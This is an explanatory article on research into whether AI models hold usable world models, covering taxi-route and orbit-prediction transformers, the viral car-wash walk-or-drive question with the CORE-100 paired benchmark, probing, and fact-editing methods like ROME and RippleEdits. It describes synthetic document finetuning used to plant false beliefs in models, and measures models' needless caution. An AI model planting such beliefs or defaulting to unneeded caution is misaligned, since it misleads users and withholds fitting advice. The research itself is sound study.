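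So Vafa and colleagues were wrong about this network's map, though right that its routes were unreliable. Their verdict on the other two networks stands. For those, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the position at only 13% and 17% of intersections. (The original probe had scored much higher, with about 91% of positions correct, perhaps because the busiest intersections counted for most of its score.) The two networks did have what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a state that indicates the direction of the destination and steers the car toward it. A goal compass with only a poor representation of the car's position is enough for an ordinary journey but helps very little after a detour.

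### Whether larger or differently trained networks do better

Training data made the biggest difference in these comparisons. Every network Beckmann and colleagues tested that was trained on random routes had a far better map than those trained on shortest routes. Size mattered less. A network with the same depth as the original but only a quarter of the width had a map about as good. It completed 78% of the hardest detour journeys, compared with 63% for the original, and lost track of its position about a third as often.

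Changing the training task can also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that attention lets a transformer look back at any earlier symbol, so training it only to predict the next symbol doesn't push it to keep a compact summary of the current situation. They therefore add a second task, in which the network must predict its next internal state from its present one and the next symbol. In the taxi world this amounts to predicting which intersection a turn leads to. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network trained this way encoded 95% of the streets correctly, compared with 82% for one of the same size with ordinary training. It was only slightly better at coping with detours, which again suggests that having a good map and keeping track of one's position on it are separate abilities.

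General-purpose language models are much larger, and some can now navigate well if the prompt contains a map. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave models small maps made of text characters and asked for a path around the obstacles. GPT-5 succeeded in all 300 attempts on three complete maps. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of its attempts on the easiest map and in none on the other two. Because the prompt supplied the map, these results show progress in planning but don't show whether such a model would form a map from routes alone.

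### Planetary orbits

Even an accurate map may not be the one that researchers had in mind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. They wanted to know whether it had gone from prediction to explanation, as astronomy did in the seventeenth century. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that orbits are ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

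F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the finished network further to predict the force on a planet. They deliberately used few examples, because how a system generalises from little information depends on what it has already learned. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn to predict force easily.

The network's force predictions for our solar system were poor. For a larger set of systems, Vafa and colleagues had a program search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the program searched the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, distances and speeds, it found Newton's law every time.

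They also tried a small version of the test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in mid-2025. The prompt gave a planet's positions and ten values of the force, but labeled these values only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original network's failure partly to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues found that training only partly corrected this. When they read a circular orbit from the vectors for these symbols, it came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distances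 this badly can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

They trained new networks that received the coordinates as plain numbers, with some random noise to make them robust, and varied how many past positions each could use. Probes then gave the following results, where 1 means that a simple weighted sum of the network's activity recovers the quantity exactly:

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
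|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long record, a network can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it needs something closer to Newton's method. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is a short step in time, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the Sun. To get this term right, the network has to calculate the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

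This reply shows that a transformer can represent force, so the first network's failure was not inevitable, but it does not show that a transformer will discover Newton's law. The Sun's pull had the same strength in all of Liu and colleagues' simulations, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass, and it could not have inferred the Sun's mass from two positions anyway. Liu and colleagues also relied entirely on probes. By the standard of the Othello experiments, the next step would be to alter the network's representation of force and see whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

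The network with the long record may well know the shape of the orbit, but an observer who said it knew the law of gravity would be crediting it with the observer's own knowledge of Newton. Testing the network on a planet whose speed had been changed by a passing star would help to separate the two claims. A network that works from the force could predict the planet's path from its new motion, while one that continues an ellipse would at first predict the old path.

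### Many local maps

A network may also have many local maps that are each accurate for certain routes or positions but don't fit together. In the ring road example, one part of a network might correctly predict what follows the short cut from A, and another part might correctly predict what follows two moves round the ring from A, even if nothing in the network represents that both routes lead to junction C.

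Millière and Buckner leave room for this possibility by distinguishing two standards. A minimal world model is a set of internal states that mirrors the structure of some domain and guides behaviour. A globally coherent one must also respect the constraints of the domain as a whole. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to the higher standard when it says that a world model should ideally be a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. With such a model of Othello, whenever a move changed the real board, the internal board would change in the corresponding way.

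Othello-GPT clearly meets the lower standard. Millière and Buckner doubt that it meets the higher one, because later research found that it works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that sometimes conflict. One rule might assign a disc to a player based only on two recent moves nearby. But many narrow rules can contribute to a single board, just as a person may use several rough clues to work out one location. The network's use of such rules therefore doesn't settle whether the resulting board is consistent.

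In their 2024 tests, Vafa and colleagues also applied their two measures to Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well on both and kept playing legally when they forced unusual moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as they interfered. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000 before Li and colleagues set some aside for testing, so the difference may not be due only to the players' skill. Local maps seem to describe the championship network better than the one trained on random games.

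In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues found another sign of incomplete maps. They took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to produce the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the errors frequently left the set of legal moves unchanged. The researchers inferred that networks tend to group positions that allow the same moves, and to keep only as much of the board as predicting the next move requires.

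Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal states, but the network could still tell individual intersections apart. A smaller network that they followed through training learned the groups first and the individual intersections later. The grouping also made the network more robust, since confusing two intersections with the same exits does no immediate harm. So grouping positions by their legal moves does not by itself show that a network lacks a complete map.

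The idea of local maps fits the taxi networks trained on shortest routes and the first orbit network, with its five laws of force. It also makes the projection thesis partly true of them. When an observer speaks of a taxi network's "map of Manhattan", the network may contain the pieces of a map while the observer only assumes that they join up. A tester can look for places where they don't by bringing the network to the same intersection by two routes, giving it the same destination, and comparing what it does next. If the results differ, the tester still has to look inside the network, because in the 94 pairs that failed Beckmann and colleagues' test, the network had the right position both times.

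## The car wash question and whether a model uses the unstated fact

Researchers could check networks trained on taxi routes and Othello games against a complete description of a small world. Nobody has such a description of the everyday world that chat assistants give advice about, but a tester can ask a question that depends on one fact everybody knows. A question of this kind spread across social media in February 2026: if somebody wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive?

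Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should drive, because the car has to be there. Many chat assistants recommended walking. The best-known version is a Mastodon post of 15 February, which reported the same wrong answer from ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral. Two days earlier, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, had reported that ChatGPT's answer was already famous on X. ChatGPT had added that the car might get dirty on the way. When a Taiwanese influencer tried Gemini, it recommended driving and asked whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

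The missing fact is about what an action leaves unchanged. If the owner walks, the car stays where it is. A planner like STRIPS would get this right because its rule for walking moves only the walker. The car is still at home afterwards, so a second rule, that washing requires the car to be at the car wash, rules out the plan. But somebody would have written that second rule because they had already seen that it mattered. A language model has to pick out the requirement from everything else it has learned about cars, fuel and short walks, which is the relevance problem. A model that recommends walking fails to account for the car staying behind, much as Dennett's first robot failed to account for the bomb moving with the wagon.

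### The test of 53 models

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them that same month. As Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 chose "drive". On ten further runs, only five models chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Another 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right.

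Some of the reasons the models gave are more informative than their choices. Perplexity's Sonar got the first run right by arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food causes pollution, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car into it but still chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

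Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question through the survey company Rapidata, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than the people. Those who said "walk" presumably knew that a car has to be at the car wash but answered too quickly to think of it. Their mistakes are a reason not to conclude from a model's wrong answer that it lacks the fact.

### Whether the question is too odd to be fair

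Some people blamed the question instead of the models. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The complaint is partly fair, because people normally ask whether to walk or drive when both are possible. A listener might therefore suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the owner only wants to ask about prices.

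*The Car Wash Test*, a blog post, uses the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to answer the objection that models may have taken the question in an unusual sense. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the car works, is with its owner and needs washing at the place mentioned. But Grice's account also supports the objection, because a cooperative speaker doesn't usually ask a question with only one possible answer. The models' explanations are better evidence against it. A model that had taken the question in an unusual sense would probably have mentioned where the car was, but according to Wunderlich, the wrong answers mentioned only the short distance, the fuel saved and the environment.

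The question also quickly stopped being new. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that models no longer failed it because it was on Reddit and they had learned it. When Opper later polled models, one that answered in favour of driving cited the published test and named two models that pass it. A right answer to the original question is therefore now weak evidence that a model uses the unstated fact, and researchers have written variants.

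Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%. One category has five questions like the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair the user's boat. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on this category, and GPT-4o got none right. In both examples the right answer is to take the vehicle, so a model that always recommended taking the vehicle would get them right without considering whether the vehicle itself needs to get there.

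### Why "drive" is ambiguous evidence

Yubo Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their study, *The Model Says Walk*, on this ambiguity. A model may answer "drive" because it takes into account that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question about whether to walk or drive. The two kinds of model give different answers only when the car isn't needed. If the owner is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the first model answers "walk" and the second still answers "drive".

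They therefore use a paired test, which asks the same question with and without the decisive fact and checks whether the answer changes. They call the unstated requirement a constraint. In the Active version the constraint applies, so the right choice is the more cautious action, such as driving. In the Removed version a small edit makes the constraint irrelevant, so the easier action is right. If pA is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action in the Active version, and pR is the rate at which it does so in the Removed version, its selectivity is

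S = pA − pR

A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so its selectivity is S = 1 − 1 = 0. It would score 100% on an ordinary test, which measures only pA. A model that always says "walk" also has S = 0, as does one that tosses a coin. A model that says "drive" when the car is needed and "walk" when it isn't has S = 1 − 0 = 1.

To compare S with ordinary accuracy, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions, which comes to (1 + S) / 2. The model that always drives gets 50% on this scale. Ordinary accuracy is higher than the paired score by

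pA − (1 + S) / 2 = ½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

pR is the rate of needless caution, and 1 − pA is the rate of missing the constraint. An ordinary test therefore makes a model look too good if the model is needlessly cautious more often than it misses the constraint.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues first studied seven models whose weights are public: five from the Qwen family, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They did not have the models write an answer. They read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" from the network and calculated

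s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means that the model prefers walking. They did this for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where it is sensible to walk if the shop is near. These are some of the results:

| Model | s for coffee 10 m away | s for a car wash 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which it would drive for coffee | Shortest at which it would drive to the car wash |
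|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | none | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For a car wash 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive", and "walk" was still more probable at one kilometre. At 100 metres, six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question.

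Each model's curve for the car wash had much the same shape as its curve for coffee, with a correlation of at least 0.80, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car determined the answer, s would stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues would expect a flat line. They conclude that the constraint shifts the decision but does not determine it. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer because it had little preference for walking, even for coffee, and that preference still depended on distance in the same way.

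On a logarithmic scale, the weights of independent reasons add up, so a thinker who gave proper weight to both the distance and the need for the car could also produce parallel curves. In the six models, however, the shift is too small. In Qwen3-32B, the need for the car lowers s by about 2.9 on average, while the preference for walking starts at 8.4 for a very short trip. The model treats the car more as one consideration against walking, like bad weather, than as something without which the trip is pointless.

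These figures describe which answer the networks prefer before they write any reasoning, which can differ from their final answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to prefer driving here, but it had answered "drive" in only one of ten runs of Opper's test.

### The Heuristic Override Benchmark and CORE-100

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, competes with an unstated constraint. They gave it to 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. The average was only 61.5% when the constraint was that some object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. For the other four kinds of constraint, such as a shop that doesn't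 offer the service or a tool that can't do the job, the averages were between 82% and 93%. In 19 scenarios that differed in the strength of the cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker.

Eleven of the 14 models did worse on prompts rewritten to remove the constraint, which suggests that some of their right answers came from a tendency to answer cautiously. But the rewriting often changed more than the constraint. The rewritten prompts differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, and when Li and colleagues checked 100 of the pairs, only four matched closely enough to meet the standard they later adopted.

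They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with closely matched versions. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the sensible choice because a person can carry a lamp. The Active and Removed versions of each scenario differ in length by at most two words. Each scenario also has an Explicit version that states the constraint, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry, and a control version that adds an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the colour of the couch's cover.

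Five people rated every version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario could enter the set only if at least four raters agreed on the better action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed between versions. Li and colleagues finalized the scenarios before showing them to any model. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

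| | pA (ordinary accuracy) | pR (needless caution) | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 |
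| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

All ten models scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on paired accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on ordinary accuracy, with no mistakes, but fourth on paired accuracy, because in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the cautious action in both versions. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, with 92% ordinary accuracy and 80.5% paired accuracy.

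The order of the top five models is uncertain because their uncertainty ranges overlap, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is far too small to be meaningful. The human figure is also somewhat too high, because the same ratings determined which scenarios were included. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much more reliable.

In sixteen of the scenarios, as in the car wash question, something has to be at the destination. On these, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of Active answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. When somebody needs new tyres and the shop is across the street, models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the problem. That is true of GPT-5.4 but not of the whole group, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every Active version of these scenarios right, and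 DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96% right.

A model with low selectivity can still give good advice. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to a car wash without the car wastes the whole trip, so an adviser unsure what the user wanted might reasonably recommend driving. Selectivity measures whether the decisive fact changes the answer, and a cautious habit can produce good advice without using that fact.

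### Prompts that make a model name its goal

If a model has the fact but doesn't use it, a different prompt might get the model to use it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking the question 20 times under each condition, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| Added to the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
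| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, plus details about the user and the car | 6 |
| The same adviser instruction, plus steps that name the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Adviser instruction, details and steps together | 19 |

Supplying the details, including the fact that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the score only to 30%. The four steps gave the model no new information but raised the score to 85%. Jo attributes this to the step that makes the model name the task. In all 17 right answers, the model had described the task mainly in terms of the car, for instance as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described a task for the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, that requirement is part of the text it uses to predict its next words.

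The benefit depended on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same short prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then tried the four steps inside the much longer prompt of a commercial interview coach, using two user profiles. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one profile and six of 20 with the other. The long prompt also included an instruction to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made the model answer before it reasoned. One response began by recommending walking, then went through the four steps and correctly noted that the car had to be at the car wash. That response fits Jo's explanation, but the two prompts differ in many other ways, and the study didn't test those differences separately.

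Jo asked only the Active version of the question. A prompt that makes a model consider how to get the car somewhere might also make it recommend driving to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on CORE-100 with four models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1. They prompted the models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model produced a reliable gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 when it was prompted to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimated changes were negative.

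Prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of Heuristic Override Benchmark prompts it got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. But on CORE-100, the same prompt lowered its selectivity by 0.044 because it made the model more cautious where caution was unnecessary. The two benchmarks differ in format, grading and how well their pairs match, so the conflicting results may have more than one cause. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed its ordinary accuracy.

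These results do not refute Jo's. Li and colleagues did not test the four-step prompt or run any prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the Active versions. GPT-5.4 did have room, since nearly all its Active mistakes were on scenarios where something had to be at the destination. Yet each of the three main prompts raised its Active accuracy by only 0.004. Evidently, a model asked to list what its goal requires can still leave out the requirement that matters.

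### Looking for the constraint inside two models

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, three of the same researchers (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) trained probes on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, to tell from a network's internal activity whether a prompt was an Active or a Removed version. The best probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the probe's signal was only weakly related to how strongly the model preferred the right answer.

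They then gave the model the Explicit version of a scenario, copied its internal state at the end of the prompt from one layer, and pasted this into the same layer while the model processed the Active version. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the average log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one from 1.40 to 7.78, or from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure barely changed the figure, from 0.49 to 0.42. The paper's title reflects the finding that both models contain the information but do not reliably use it.

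The change to Qwen3-14B is good evidence that the copied state can affect the decision. If that state had simply contained the answer "drive", pasting it into the Removed versions should have strongly favoured driving there too. It lowered the log-odds of the right answer in those versions only from 1.66 to 0.82, or from odds of about 5 to 1 to about 2 to 1, though this drop is still a side effect of the repair. For GPT-OSS-20B, this one change at one layer does not help, but Li, Krishnan and Padman acknowledge that altering several layers might.

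Their claim that the models know the constraint is less secure, because a probe can tell two sets of prompts apart by other differences between them. If the Removed versions tended to be longer or to mention errands such as collecting a gift card, a probe could learn to use those features to classify even scenarios it had not seen before. They took their scenarios from the Heuristic Override Benchmark and called the selection CORE100, but it was not the set that human raters later validated.

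The paper also reports behavioural results for 14 models, collected in May 2026, and some of these look wrong. They suggest that asking a model to think step by step makes it far more likely to be needlessly cautious. The instruction supposedly lowered accuracy on the Removed versions by 40 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47 for GPT-5.4, but on the validated CORE-100 pairs the falls were 1.3 and 0.3 points. In a separate test of longer reasoning, the reported accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on Removed versions was between −2% and 4%, but accuracy can't be negative.

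A test of graders in *The Model Says Walk* offers a possible explanation. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses from CORE-100 whose choices they already knew. When GPT-5.4 saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When they also gave it the constraint from the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed versions as wrong. A grader with this information can make models appear much more cautious than they are. Qwen3-32B graded all the behavioural answers for Li, Krishnan and Padman, who do not say whether they gave it the constraint. Until somebody regrades those answers, the CORE-100 figures are the better guide to what the prompts do. This problem doesn't affect the probes and the copied states, which do not depend on a grader.

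As Li and colleagues suggest, CORE-100 would also be a better set of prompts for the probes. When the versions differ by only one or two words, a probe has far fewer irrelevant differences to rely on.

### Having a fact and using it

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may lack the fact that the car has to be there, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. The tester can't tell which is true from the car wash question alone or from the paired test, because either kind of model would say "walk" in both versions. The tester has to ask about the fact separately.

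| | Does a car have to be at the car wash to get clean? | Walk or drive to wash the car? | Walk or drive to buy a gift card there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | no, or a guess | walk | walk |
| Has the fact but doesn't use it | yes | walk | walk |
| Has a habit of driving | any answer | drive | drive |
| Has the fact and uses it | yes | drive | walk |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs in the second row, at least when it gets the bare question. After each of its 20 wrong answers to that question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 19 times. Jo admits that this was a leading question, but it did not include the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. Given these corrections and the 17 right answers with the four-step prompt, it is very unlikely that the model answered wrongly because it didn't know this fact.

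CORE-100's Explicit versions give similar evidence about other models. Stating the constraint, rather than adding an irrelevant detail, raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. These models could use the constraint when it was stated, but this doesn't establish that they had already learned it. A model that had not learned that couches are heavy could also use a sentence saying so.

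Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue more generally that such failures come from suppressed rather than missing knowledge. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5%, and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the 12 models, in 8.8%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed.

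They then took the cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek R1 had noticed the problem but helped anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, each model answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. This is not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The result shows that a model can have a fact, and even write it down, and still give advice that ignores it. It doesn't show what the models knew in the many other cases where they went straight to the calculation.

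Newell's definition of knowledge has the awkward result that whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows the car must be at the car wash depends on the prompt. An observer predicting its answer to the bare question should not credit it with this knowledge, because it never acts on the fact. When the prompt includes Jo's four steps, the observer should credit it with the knowledge. The network's weights are the same in both cases, so on Newell's account the knowledge belongs to the model together with its prompt.

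Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, are the newest models in any of these tests, and much stronger ones have come out since. Wu and colleagues found that models avoided many more of the test's traps when told to check first whether a request is feasible. But none of the requests is paired with a similar one that is feasible, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score.

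## Changing one fact in a language model and seeing what else changes

The car wash question tests whether a model uses a fact it already has. Researchers can also change a fact in a model and see which of its other answers change. Suppose they alter a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then say that the nearest river is the Tiber instead of the Seine, and that the route from Berlin runs south over the Alps instead of west into France. It should still give the same time zone, because Paris and Rome share one. A model can fail this test by changing too few of its other answers or too many.

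Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome leaves some questions without a settled answer. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the World's Fair of 1889, which took place in Paris. If the tower is in Rome, the fair may have been there too, or somebody may have moved the tower afterwards.

### What theories of rational revision leave open

The best-known theory of how a rational thinker should take in new information is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a thinker's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. Expansion, written K + ψ, adds the sentence ψ and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ ψ, gives up ψ and enough other beliefs that ψ no longer follows. Revision, K * ψ, adds ψ and keeps the beliefs consistent. *ZX-Calculus* (2026) gives the standard equation that connects them:

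K * ψ = (K ÷ ¬ψ) + ψ

The thinker first gives up the belief that ψ is false and then adds ψ. The theory also sets conditions on the result, which *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) puts into plain language. The thinker must believe ψ, and it must believe nothing beyond its old beliefs, ψ and what follows from them. The way ψ is worded must not affect the result.

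These conditions require a small change but don't determine which one. Suppose a thinker believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that nothing in Paris is in Rome. To accept that the tower is in Rome, the thinker has to give up at least one of these beliefs. Anybody would give up the first, but a thinker who gave up the second and concluded that part of Paris lies inside Rome would also satisfy AGM. Logicians have proposed many ways to rank beliefs by how readily a thinker should give them up. According to *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024), none has won general acceptance.

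AGM also assumes that the thinker recognizes every logical consequence of its beliefs. The theory describes what a thinker should believe after a revision, but not how it finds the beliefs it needs to reconsider, which is the relevance problem.

### Editing the weights and training on invented documents

One way to change a fact is to alter the weights where the network seems to store it, as in ROME, a method Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feedforward part, which multiplies vectors by tables of weights. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues explain that researchers treat these parts as a memory of keys and values. When a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, one of the tables, W, receives a vector k, the key. The product Wk, the value, carries information about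 the tower, such as its city.

ROME looks for a value v* that makes the network answer "Rome", and then changes the table so that the same key produces it. If one leaves out an adjustment for how often different keys occur, the new table is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. Multiplying it by any vector at right angles to k gives the same result as before.

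The formula therefore contains something like a law of inertia, under which a key keeps its value unless it resembles the key for the Eiffel Tower. But the formula keeps the change to the numbers small, whereas AGM requires a small change in beliefs. A question that starts from Paris, such as which famous tower stands there, produces a different key, so the edited model may still answer that it is the Eiffel Tower. A related method, MEMIT, makes many such edits at once, and another, MEND, trains a second network to compute the edits.

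The other approach is to train the model further on invented documents, which researchers call synthetic document finetuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then plans and writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The researchers train the model they want to change on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the trained model tends to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

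In synthetic document finetuning, nobody chooses which weights to change. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) found that models recall facts from further training partly through attention and partly through the feedforward parts of the last layers, so such a fact need not be stored in one place. Apollo Research, a safety lab, uses the method and describes its adjustments to it in a May 2026 post, *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*.

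### RippleEdits

Early tests of edited models mostly checked whether a model gave the new answer, gave it again when the question was reworded, and kept its answers about unrelated facts. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues added questions about connected facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits, half using real recent facts and half using invented ones. In one example, the musician Prince is given a brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also answer that Prince is Carminowe's brother. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should include Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the label's founder. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

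Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions about facts that the model had known before. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, in percent correct:

| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a simple rule (Carminowe's brother is Prince) | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new fact plus one about the new person (the professions of Prince's siblings) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
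| The new fact plus one that leads to it (the siblings of Paisley Park's founder) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the same person that should stay the same (Prince's mother) | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most surprising, because the model had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit. Afterward it got about three in five wrong, though the edit should not have changed any of these answers. Larger models did better, though not always by much. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME to change facts about well-known subjects, GPT-2 XL still answered 18.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, and 50.8% for GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion.

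Across all models and sets of edits, the three methods averaged between 38% and 66%. These averages include an easy test that asked about the same subject under another name, and every method did well on it. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) cites a separate test with questions of two to four steps, in which accuracy fell as the number of steps increased.

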